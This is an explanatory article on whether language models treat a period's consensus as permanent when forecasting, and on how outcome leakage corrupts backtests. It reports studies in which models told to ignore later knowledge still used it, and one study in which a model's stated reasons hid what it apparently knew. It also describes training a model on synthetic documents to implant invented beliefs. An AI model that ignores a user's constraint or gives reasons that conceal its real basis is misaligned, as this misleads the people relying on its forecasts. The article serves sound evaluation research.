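# How language models forecast reversals of a view that dominated their training data

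## Knowledge cutoffs, dominant views and reversals

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text written before a cutoff date. Users ask them what will happen after that date, for instance whether a recession is coming or how capable AI systems will be in two years. The training text contains the opinions of its period as well as the facts. If nearly everyone who wrote about a subject took one view of it for granted, a model trained on their writing may forecast as if that view could not turn out wrong.

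Training works roughly like this. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

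$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model as first learning to approximate the distribution of its training text, a task statisticians call density estimation. The model is therefore trained to match what people wrote, with no information about what happened afterwards. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. This can bring in newer material, which is one reason a model's real cutoff is hard to determine, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025).

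A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 as the cutoff for that model, the company's flagship. The page also lists web search among the model's tools, so the model can look up information from after its cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives each model a "training data cutoff", when its data end, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which its knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 these were July 2025 and January 2025, while a later edition of the page lists one model for which both are January 2026. Outside tests can put the effective cutoff much earlier than the stated one. *Dated Data* (2024) reported this for a variety of models, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reported a gap of ten quarters for Llama-3.3-70B.

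Temporal generalisation is how well a model performs on text and events later than its training data. Some decline in performance is unavoidable, because training text from 2020 cannot contain the news of 2022, but the kind of decline matters for forecasting.

### Three ways to be wrong about the future

A dominant view is a claim that most texts in a field assert or take for granted during a given period. A reversal is an outcome that contradicts the view or breaks the trend behind it. One example of a dominant view is the belief that AI capabilities rise with compute, the amount of computing power used to train a system. Much of the writing on modern AI argues for this belief or assumes it, and it may well remain true. Can a model trained on that writing still give a sensible probability that the belief will stop being true?

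A model may answer a question about AI progress incorrectly because it lacks a fact. For example, if a laboratory released a better system a month after the model's training cutoff, the model would still name the old one as the best. One news item in the prompt would fix that error.

Or the model may extend a trend too far. Given benchmark scores of 40, 60 and 80 per cent in successive years, it may forecast 100 per cent for the next, although the questions still unsolved are often the hardest. This error need not involve any opinion about AI, since the model might make it with a column of unlabelled numbers.

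A model treats a dominant view as structural when it forecasts as if a view that held in one period were a lasting law. For example, it gives a one per cent chance that a training run with ten times the compute will bring no clear improvement, and it does not change that estimate when the prompt describes three recent runs that brought none. The study of reversals concerns only this failure. Missing facts and overextended trends are often mistaken for it because all three can produce the same wrong answer.

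Most dominant views survive most years, so a model that gave a reversal a five per cent chance may have been right to do so even if the reversal happened that year.

### "Mind the Gap" and the cost of old training data

DeepMind's *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early measurement of temporal generalisation in neural language models. It begins by criticising the usual practice of splitting text at random into training and test sets, which tests a model on the same years it learned from. In use, a model handles text written after its training data end.

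They therefore trained pairs of models and tested each pair on the same 24,000 documents, a thousand for each month of 2018 and 2019. The "time-stratified" model learned only from documents up to September 2017. The "control" model learned from a training set of the same size that included other documents from 2018 and 2019. Both had 287 million parameters. Any difference between them therefore came from the dates of the training text, not its amount.

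The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal per token (per word, in this study). Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were picking among 20 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Corpus | Control | Time-stratified | Gap | Share of control's training data from 2018–2019 |
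|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2007–2019 | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection, 1969–2019 | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers, 1986–2019 | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Where the control model had more text from the test years (last column), the older model fell further behind, so the gap of "up to 16 per cent" partly reflects how fast that news collection had been growing. The older model did worse in every comparison, though, including those on German news (15 per cent) and earlier test years.

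The gap also widened month by month across 2018 and 2019. To see whether it would keep widening, Lazaridou and colleagues trained eleven models on equally large sets, with training periods that ended at half-year intervals going back to September 2012. Perplexity on the 2018–2019 test set kept rising as the time between training and test periods grew.

The paper calls model size "a key driver behind recent progress", which is typical of how people wrote about scaling in 2021. To see whether a larger model would cope better, the team trained a time-stratified model with 448 million parameters, about 60 per cent more than the smaller one. Its perplexity was 5.5 per cent lower overall, but the gap grew at a rate that did not differ significantly from the smaller model's, and by late 2019 the small model with recent data beat the large one without. This is decent evidence that a modest increase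 in size does not stop a model from going out of date, but weak evidence about today's systems, because the study compared only two sizes and both are tiny by current standards.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three large web collections and tested every model on every year. They subtracted the loss (mean surprisal) of the model trained on the test year from each result, because some years are harder to predict than others. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between training and test year, and it grew faster when the test year came after the training year. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to address the problem without newer data. They took models trained on successive periods and estimated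 the parameters of a model for the next period, either by averaging the old parameters or by extending their trend. No method consistently beat the latest model, and moving the parameters against the trend sometimes worked better than moving them along it.

### Why a higher perplexity is not a bad forecast

These measurements don't prove that language models cannot foresee change. In *Mind the Gap*, common nouns, the most frequent class of word, drove the overall decline, while performance fell fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The older model did badly on names such as "Bolsonaro" and "Pompeo". The decline on common nouns may only reflect a change in the subjects the news covered, and the errors on names come from missing facts. Two further tests are consistent with this explanation. On 438 questions about who held which government office in 2019, accuracy fell as the gap between the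 end of the training data and 2019 grew. On questions about news stories from 2009, with the story itself in the prompt, a model trained on data to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on data to the end of 2009.

Perplexity also barely changes with the probability a model gives to the word that carries a reversal. Suppose a 500-word article reports that some long-rising quantity fell, and two models give the same probability to every word except "fell", to which one gives 1 per cent and the other 50 per cent. The models differ greatly as forecasters, but their total surprisal differs by only ln 50, or about 3.9. Spread over 500 words, that would lower perplexity from 22 for the first model to about 21.8 for the second. The difference is under one per cent, while the smallest gap in the table is above six per cent.

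A language model predicts each word from the ones before it, so once a headline has announced the reversal, the rest of the article becomes easy to predict. Lazaridou and colleagues measured a similar effect with words that were new or newly common in the test years. Such a word had a perplexity of about 695 at its first appearance in a document and about 76 at its second, provided the first was still within the text the model could draw on. An article can therefore have ordinary perplexity after its opening line even if the model would have assigned almost no probability to the event it reports.

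The error can also run in the opposite direction. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked bits per character, a measure related to perplexity that divides surprisal by the length of the text. They found that it fell sharply on scientific papers around March 2024, so models had apparently become better at predicting newer text. The researchers attribute the fall to people starting to write more like ChatGPT.

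### Nostalgia, neophilia and degeneration

To test something closer to forecasting, Zhu and colleagues also asked models questions about events, and they proposed three terms for what might go wrong. Nostalgia bias is relying too heavily on historical data, so that the generated text reflects the perspectives, styles or information that prevailed in past training data. Neophilia bias is giving too much weight to novelty and future trends at the expense of established information. Temporal degeneration is the decline in a model's performance after its release. They used the release date as the cutoff because training data ends before then, so it cannot include questions from after that date.

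The word "perspectives" in the definition of nostalgia bias brings it very close to the idea of treating a dominant view as structural, but the test for the bias is much broader. It used questions from forecasting platforms that offered ranges as answers. One asked for President Biden's approval rating on June 7, 2024, in bands two points wide. A model was counted as having nostalgia bias if it answered questions from an earlier period more accurately than questions from the 20 months before its release, and neophilia bias if it answered them less accurately. Across 30 models and three earlier periods, nostalgia bias was the most common result, followed by "no significant difference" and then neophilia bias.

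Models may do better on older events simply because people keep writing about them, which leaves more text to train on. A model trained on ten accounts of 2019 for every account of 2023 will do better on 2019 whether or not it favors older views.

The results for degeneration have a similar weakness. GPT-4o answered 62 per cent of questions correctly for the period before its release and 39 per cent for July and August 2024. But the training text could have reported the outcomes of many of the earlier questions, so the higher figure mixes recall with forecasting, and accuracy should fall somewhat when recall stops helping. The scoring also did not separate questions on which the old state of affairs continued from those on which it ended, and the failure with dominant views would show only in the second group.

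### What a tester has to settle

To test whether a model treats the compute view as structural, we first need to establish what information was available to the model. If its training text already reported the reversal, a correct answer comes from memory. A wrong answer may result only from missing information if the prompt left out evidence that any forecaster at the time would have had.

A model's output is plainly a forecast only if it gives a probability for a defined event by a fixed date. An essay on the outlook for AI doesn't do this, and neither does the probability the model assigns to a sentence. The test set also needs questions on which the dominant view held up. Otherwise, a model that always predicts a reversal would get full marks.

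Marking forecasts only as right or wrong can hide the difference a tester wants to measure. If the reversal happened, a model that gave it a 1 per cent chance and a model that gave it 40 per cent are both marked wrong, because both probabilities are below 50 per cent. Scoring the probabilities themselves distinguishes the two models.

The usual baseline is a no-change forecast, which assumes that the present state will continue. It is harder to beat than it sounds. When Thomas and colleagues forecast the test scores of 19 language models, assuming that next year's score would equal this year's gave an average error about a third lower than averaging all past years. So a model that forecasts no change may be forecasting well, and missing a reversal that every other forecaster also missed is weak evidence that it forecasts badly. Stronger evidence would be the model still giving the reversal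 a one per cent chance when people with the same evidence had moved to thirty.

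## How a period's consensus can enter a model's forecasts

A model might keep the chance of a reversal at one per cent while people with the same evidence move to thirty. One explanation is that most writers of a period assert the dominant view, and training makes the model reproduce claims about as often as writers make them. On this account, when a user asks for a forecast, the model gives a probability close to that frequency, and contrary facts in the prompt hardly change it. Each of these steps could fail, and researchers have tested the early ones much more than the late ones.

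### Frequency in text and probability in the world

Cross-entropy is the usual name for the loss that training lowers, the mean surprisal per token. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) restates a well-known property of it. For any context $s$, meaning the text so far,

$$\ell_s(p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_s \,\|\, p_s) + C$$

Here $p^*_s$ is the distribution of words that follow $s$ in the training text, $p_s$ is the model's prediction, and $C$ doesn't depend on the model. The middle term measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. A model therefore scores best when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, though no real model matches them exactly.

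Now take an invented case. A hundred texts discuss whether some trend will last another five years. In 95 of them the writer expects it to continue, and in 5 the writer expects it to end. History also offers 20 comparable consensuses, of which 3 reversed within five years. If the model gives probability $p$ to "continue", its average loss over the hundred texts is

$$L(p) = -0.95\ln p - 0.05\ln(1-p)$$

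The average loss per text is lowest at $p = 0.95$. If a model answered with the historical base rate of 85 per cent, its loss would be about 0.05 higher, so training would push it back towards 95 per cent. An answer of 85 per cent implies a 15 per cent chance of a reversal, three times the 5 per cent implied by an answer of 95.

The base rate is also uncertain. If only 5 per cent of such consensuses reversed in the long run, a sample of 20 would still contain three or more reversals about 8 per cent of the time. A consensus is some evidence for what it claims, but the hundredth article repeating it adds very little, especially if the writers have been reading one another.

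Text can also be more one-sided than the beliefs of the people who wrote it. Suppose each of the hundred writers thought the trend had an 85 per cent chance of continuing. All hundred might write that it will continue, since that is the more likely outcome. The training text would then be unanimous even though no writer was certain.

A model could still forecast well despite this. In the invented case, 95 per cent is the correct probability that the next writer will make the claim. A request for the probability of the event is a different context, and training text also contains betting odds, numerical forecasts and histories of failed consensuses. A model that had learned all of this well could give 95 per cent for the claim and 85 per cent for the event. The explanation works only if the model carries the frequency of a claim over into its forecasts.

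### Evidence that models copy the more frequent claim

Language models repeat popular errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested them on 817 questions in 38 categories. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Its false answers often matched common misconceptions, and larger models did worse. Those models are now obsolete, and nobody controlled how often each misconception appeared in their training text.

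Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one version, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, models of up to 3.08 billion parameters gave the false rule's answer about half the probability. Small models also showed no preference for the truth on Wikipedia paragraphs with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

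The models' preference then depended on how often each rule appeared. They preferred the false rule in 72 per cent of comparisons when it supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when it supplied 80 per cent.

Correct solutions had a modest advantage over random errors, but none over errors that followed a pattern. When half of the training solutions were correct and each of the others contained a random mistake, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability divided among it and every mistake the generator could have made.

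A dominant view resembles the single rule because its supporters make much the same claim, while doubters tend to disagree about when and why the trend will end. Krestnikov shows that when probability is split among many wrong answers, each of them loses a one-to-one comparison, whatever their combined share. A consensus could win in the same way even after most writers have stopped holding it. If 40 texts expect a trend to continue and 60 expect it to end, with six texts for each of ten different endings, continuation is still the most probable single answer.

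Extending this result from mathematics to forecasting is an inference, though. The experiment's training data contained the correct solution to every problem, whereas no text from before the cutoff can contain the outcome of a later event. Krestnikov also makes no claims about commercial models.

A model might even exaggerate the majority view. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) derives conditions under which recommender systems built on transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, turn small differences in the frequency of items into disproportionate differences in how often users see them. If forecasts worked the same way, a 95 per cent majority could come out as 99 per cent. This is only a possibility, because the analysis is theoretical and concerns recommendations by services such as shops and streaming platforms.

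Later training can change the probabilities again. Before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred answers, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that after this stage, a model's probabilities may depart from the frequencies that minimise cross-entropy.

Later training may also add opinions. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes geopolitical bias in language models to this stage rather than to the original text. Among the Chinese models it tested, Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China over Western-aligned countries, while Baichuan 2 slightly favoured the Western-aligned countries on average. If a chatbot is overconfident about a consensus, the original text is therefore only one possible cause. Testing the same model before and after the later training would help to separate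 the effects of that training from those of the text.

### What models learn about change

A model could avoid favoring a claim just because it was frequent in the training data if it had learned which kinds of claim tend to stop being true. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They further trained T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, on news from 2010 to 2018, using a million articles for each year. They trained one version on sentences without dates and another on sentences with the year in front, such as "year: 2014". Each version then had to fill in missing names in sentences like "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", for each year up to 2020.

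The undated version often gave whichever name had been more prominent over the whole training period. It named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, although she had left the post in 2018, while the dated version named Jerome Powell. The error came from the large number of articles about Yellen, which were accurate when journalists wrote them.

No version predicted the facts that changed after 2018. The dated version still scored higher on questions about 2019 and 2020 (22.2 against 19.8 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer), because it was better at predicting the facts that stayed the same.

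Dhingra and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and changed the year to each year from 2019 to 2029. Every model gave the old answer less probability as the year got later. In the dated version, the drop was steeper for facts with several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts with only one.

They also wrote 86 questions about the future locations of things, some of which never move (the Space Needle) and some of which move every year (the NBA All-Star Game). Both versions trained on the news were most uncertain about locations that change often and least uncertain about permanent ones. A T5 model without the news training was about equally confident about all of them. They chose the questions by hand, and they point out that their measure of uncertainty also rises when a question has more plausible answers.

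A model can learn that some facts are less durable than others, which it couldn't learn just by counting claims. But it learns this from past changes, such as the many reports in news archives of footballers switching clubs and ministers losing office. A view that has dominated a field since the field began has no reversals on record, so the same kind of learning would make a model *more* confident in it. To anticipate a reversal, the model would have to generalise from what happened to consensuses in other fields. Dhingra and colleagues tested facts such as people's clubs, employers and offices, but not opinions, so their results leave open whether models generalise in this way.

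### Extrapolation without an opinion

A model can also overextend a trend with no opinion behind it, and the cleanest way to check for that is to take the words away. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models charts of artificial series that followed the rule

$$x_t = \mu + \rho x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\rho$ is persistence, the share of the current value that carries over to the next period. They set $\mu$ to 0 and the standard deviation of the shocks to 20, and generated 100 series for each of six values of $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Each model received a chart of the first 40 values and forecast the next two. It then received the actual next value and forecast again, for five rounds in all.

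To find the persistence that the forecasts implied, the researchers regressed them on the latest value:

$$F_t x_{t+s} = c + \hat{\rho}^{\,s} x_t + u_t$$

$F_t x_{t+s}$ is the forecast made at time $t$ for $s$ periods ahead, and $\hat{\rho}$ is the perceived persistence. If the latest value is 50 and true persistence is 0.2, the best forecast for the next period is 10. A model that consistently forecast 30 in such cases would have a perceived persistence of 0.6, meaning it treats a passing deviation as a fairly lasting one. At a persistence of 1, the best forecast is no change.

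In forecasts one period ahead, the larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came close to the true persistence at every setting. The models the study classes as smaller (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated it, especially when it was low. People made the same mistake in the experiment the test was modelled on.

The larger models lost their advantage when forecasting five periods ahead, because they too overestimated persistence at that horizon, and small overestimates compound with each period. If the true persistence is 0.6, only about 8 per cent of today's deviation should remain after five periods ($0.6^5$), but a model that estimates it at 0.8 will forecast about 33 per cent. Telling the larger models what kind of process had produced the series made even their one-period forecasts worse.

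Questions about reversals usually look years ahead, so the five-period result is more relevant. A similar problem occurs with real series. The agents in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) smoothed towards the recent trend when an indicator turned sharply. But the artificial charts contained no consensus for a model to copy. If a model is overconfident that AI progress will continue, a tester can check whether opinions in the training text contributed by giving it the same numbers without labels. If the forecasts are the same, those opinions probably contributed nothing. The models in the chart experiment all date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

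Some evidence suggests otherwise. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, tested four models on invented financial data and found them more rational than people on several measures, with weaker herding and loss aversion. Strong extrapolation appeared when the prompt described an investor who believes that trends persist, with forecasts carrying forward 88 per cent of the latest deviation.

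This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks, because the baseline prompt described an analytical investor who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The comparison mostly shows that a prompt can make a model extrapolate. It doesn't establish how a model forecasts when the prompt gives it no persona.

### Errors inherited from human forecasters

A model's forecast may be wrong mainly because people of the period misjudged the odds, not because of how many texts repeated their view. The model would then have learned their reasoning from training text that was full of it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) argues that models inherited their forecasting biases from people in this way.

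The study used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, with known outcomes from 2019 to 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability of "yes" for every question. The error was this probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a positive error means too much confidence in "yes".

Spiro then sorted questions by topic and compared the models' average errors with those of the Metaculus community on questions that resolved before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Few forecasters could have consulted a chatbot before then, so matching errors would suggest that the models had learned from people rather than the reverse.

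| Topic | Questions resolved before ChatGPT | Models' mean error | Community's mean error before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +0.074 | +0.068 |
| Health | 34 | +0.121 | −0.016 |
| Society | 31 | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Technology | 16 | +0.249 | +0.250 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.87, but it rests on five points, and its p-value of 0.053 is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Much of the correlation also comes from the technology row, which has 16 questions. Without that row, it falls to about 0.55.

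The models also made their forecasts in 2025, when their training text could already have contained many of the outcomes. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the questions as probably leaked, because all three models answered them correctly with extreme confidence.

A deeper problem with the measure is that both columns subtract largely the same outcomes. If two forecasters never read the questions, and one always answered 30 per cent and the other 60 per cent, their average errors on a shared set of questions would still correlate perfectly across topics, because only the share of questions that resolved "yes" would vary. The study's other main result, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models, has the same weakness. Comparing forecasts only among questions with the same outcome would remove the problem.

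Even a sound correlation would not show whether people and models share a bias or whether both made reasonable forecasts about events that turned out to be surprising.

The models' errors also can't all be inherited from these forecasters. The community's Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, was 0.084, while the best model scored 0.161 (lower is better). Models that merely copied the community's judgement should have done about as well as the community. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the community could revise its forecasts as news came in and the models were given only the question and some background. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and most training text comes from other people.

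All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Metaculus questions typically ask whether something will happen by a certain date, so the models expected too many events. This counts against the simple explanation that models expect everything to stay the same. But a dominant view can itself predict change, and the large error on technology questions would be consistent with models having absorbed optimistic writing about technology, though sixteen questions are too few to tell.

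Three newer models also shared an optimistic lean in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026). GPT-5.6, Claude-Fable-5 and GLM-5.3 each predicted gains on about 70 per cent of tasks, but prices rose on only 51 per cent. Optimistic training text could explain why models from three developers came so close to the same figure. So could all three developers training their chatbots to sound positive, and the study doesn't test either explanation.

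### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested this directly by varying how dominant a view is in the training data and then measuring forecasts of its reversal. Two steps of the explanation therefore remain untested: that the frequency of a claim in the training data affects a model's forecasts, and that the resulting forecasts change little when the model is given contrary evidence.

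Several studies approach this question indirectly, by changing the prompt. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) had a model forecast the inflation of 2021 from the same data in two roles, an experienced economist and a young one. According to the paper, the young role pulls the text towards the consensus that followed the 2008 crisis. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) independently reversed the recent price trend, the tone of the commentary and the comparison with expected earnings, to separate influences that normally occur together. Both designs would suit questions about dominant views, but neither changes the training data.

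Researchers can also change what a model has learned. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written documents about invented facts. The model's answers shifted to fit the documents, even though the original model had rated many of them as obviously synthetic. Researchers could use the same method to teach a model a consensus instead of an invented fact.

For the experiment, researchers could write the news archive of an invented world, including 20 past consensuses of which 3 reversed. They would train several copies of a model on it, changing only the share of texts that assert one current view, say 60 per cent for one copy and 95 for another. They would then ask each copy for the probability that the view will fail within five years. If every copy answers about 15 per cent, that would be evidence against the explanation. If the answers fall as the share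 rises, the explanation would have its first direct support. The researchers could also train copies on an archive with 8 past reversals instead of 3, to check whether the models use the base rate at all.

Finally, researchers would give every copy the same reports that the trend had begun to fail, then check whether the copies trained on more one-sided text revise their forecasts less.

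## Making sure the model cannot know the outcome

The experiment with an invented archive would require training new models. Most testers have only the models that companies have released, and those models' training text already covers many reversals a tester might ask about, such as the financial crisis of 2008. The first step of a test is therefore to make sure the model cannot know the outcome.

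Leakage is information about the outcome that reaches the model through its training data, the prompt or a search. It can happen even if the training text never contained the test question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that text written between the forecast date and the model's cutoff reflects what happened, so a model can pick up the outcome indirectly. For example, a tester might ask a model with a 2024 cutoff to forecast, as of mid-2007, whether American house prices will keep rising. The model's training text included many articles that mention the crash in passing.

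Leakage, where the training data includes the outcome, can make a model look very good at forecasting reversals. If a test covers ten consensuses that failed and ten that held, a model that remembers all twenty outcomes will give the failures a high probability of reversal and the others a low one. The tester will then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't assume dominant views will last. Reversals are especially likely to leak because people write about them for years, and much less about a consensus that held.

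A tester can try to keep the outcome from the model in four ways: tell it to ignore what it learned after a certain date, ask about events after its training cutoff, ask about events that haven't happened yet, or use a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen historical date.

### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

An instruction to ignore the outcome is easy to add to a prompt, and if it worked, testers could use every reversal in history. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested such instructions on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments (elsewhere they give the number as 470). Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest model's training cutoff, so all nine models could have learned the answers. The other 276 resolved after the last cutoff, so none could have.

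Each model was instructed to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date earlier than any of the outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on old and new questions. Performance was measured with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

Without the instruction to ignore answers they had seen, the models scored much higher on questions whose answers they could have learned than on the others. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of that gap.

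The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would make famous reversals harder to study this way.

Perhaps the newer questions were simply harder? Early forecasts by the Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, so people found them about equally hard. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (Li and colleagues label these as scores with the instruction, but they fit the scores without it better: 52 per cent of a 0.13 gap is about 0.07, roughly the gap they report with the instruction in place.)

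Each model's scores also got worse after its own training cutoff. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). When neither model could have known the answers, their scores were close (0.23 and 0.21).

Checking the model's reasoning for forbidden information doesn't solve the problem. The test included three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. When they were prompted to reason step by step under the instruction, 98.8 per cent of their reasoning was free of forbidden information, slightly more than for the other models. Yet they retained a larger advantage on the old questions, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the other models.

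In one of the obvious leaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100 per cent chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, although the prompt had told it not to use any knowledge from that year. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes using software to split the model's explanation into single claims, date each one, and have the model write a new answer from the permitted claims. This should catch the NATO leak, but it may miss cases where knowledge of the outcome shifts the probability without appearing in the explanation.

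A model can only leak what it has learned, so a tester should first check what it remembers. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models for the exact dates of about 300 unpredictable events, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia in 2012. If a model gave the right date, they asked again and told it to assume the current date was a week, a month or a year before the event. Nobody could have known the date that early, so a correct answer had to come from memory. Across this and three other tasks, leakage persisted in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under every style of prompt, including one that asked the model to check its own answer.

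### Why a bad forecast proves nothing either

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much economic data GPT-4o could recite. For dates before its October 2023 cutoff, it recalled some closing values of the S&P 500 exactly and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and to forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5 per cent, as it had in about half of past quarters.

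The model's accuracy was 97.6 per cent for quarters before the pretended cutoff and 98.0 per cent for quarters between that and the real cutoff. If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have fallen after 2010, but it did not. For quarters after the real cutoff, accuracy was 40 per cent, though this figure is rough because at most eight such quarters had passed when the latest version of the paper appeared.

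Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no instruction could solve the problem. Let $I_t$ be the information available at time $t$ and $\theta(I_t)$ the parameters that training on that information alone would have produced. For a question $Q$, the tester wants the first of these answers but gets the second:

$$\delta_{\theta(I_t)}(Q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta_{\theta(I_{\text{all}})}(Q, P)$$

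Here $\delta$ is the model's answer, $I_{\text{all}}$ is everything in the training data and $P$ is any added instruction. The instruction changes the input but not the parameters, so a correct answer alone doesn't show whether it came from skill or memory.

Incorrect forecasts are also hard to interpret if the model may know the outcome. Suppose a model is asked to answer as of mid-2007 and gives a crash in house prices a two per cent chance. It may be assuming that the consensus of the time would hold, or it may know about the crash and be imitating a typical forecaster of 2007. An instruction to ignore later knowledge can therefore hide a model's tendency to trust dominant views too much, or make it appear to have that tendency when it doesn't.

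Another common safeguard is masking, which means removing names and dates so that the model can't identify the episode. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's earnings call with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. The remaining text was mostly generic talk of production bottlenecks, order backlogs and a change in tax law. The model still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also identified every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

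A disguised account of the housing boom would probably be just as recognisable. A model might also recognise a famous series from its values, even with the labels removed, as suggested earlier to separate opinion from extrapolation. An invented series would be safer. Masking can still help in some tasks. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study by Glasserman and Lin in which removing company names from headlines improved GPT's trading signals, even within the training period, apparently because knowledge of the companies had distracted the model more than it had helped.

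Knowledge of the outcome can also leak in while a model prepares the evidence. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model trained before the crisis might classify a 2007 article on housing as optimistic, while one trained afterwards might classify it as negative. If a tester asks a current model to summarise what people knew in 2007, the summary may be influenced by what the model knows about the crash.

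### The same economy under a false date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, checked for leakage without access to the training data. They gave a model the same economic statistics twice, once with their real date and once with a date in 2030. For example, one prompt gave the date as May 15, 2005 and listed American growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate. The other listed the same figures but gave the date as February 15, 2030. Both told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 15, 2002. A model that followed this instruction should give much the same forecasts both times.

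They did this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 with Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, three models whose parameters are public. For each prompt, each model made 100 forecasts of growth, inflation and the interest rate a year ahead. For every model and every variable, the forecasts under real and false dates differed by more than chance would explain. The differences were most noticeable around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

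Eliseev and Seleznev then read samples of the answers for two dates whose statistics looked much alike.

| Real date | Growth | Inflation | Interest rate | Forecasts under the real date, compared with 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1% | Lower for all three variables |
| May 2021 | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0% | Higher for growth |

When given the real date, the models forecast lower growth for 2008 and higher growth for 2021, matching the direction the economy took each time. A tester who saw only those forecasts might think the models had foreseen the slump and the recovery. When the 2008 figures were dated 2030, the models read them mainly as a warning about inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave sensible reasons for its gloomy 2008 forecast without mentioning any real event, so only the comparison with 2030 gave reason to doubt it.

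The models may have used background knowledge from the time of the forecast rather than knowledge of the outcome. The crisis was widely known by November 2008, so a model that ignored the 2005 limit could have forecast a slump without using knowledge of 2009. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test with the limit set to the forecast date. The forecasts still differed, which could again reflect either background knowledge or knowledge of the outcome. But one Qwen3 answer, forecasting inflation as of August 15, 2008, explicitly leaked later information by referring to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

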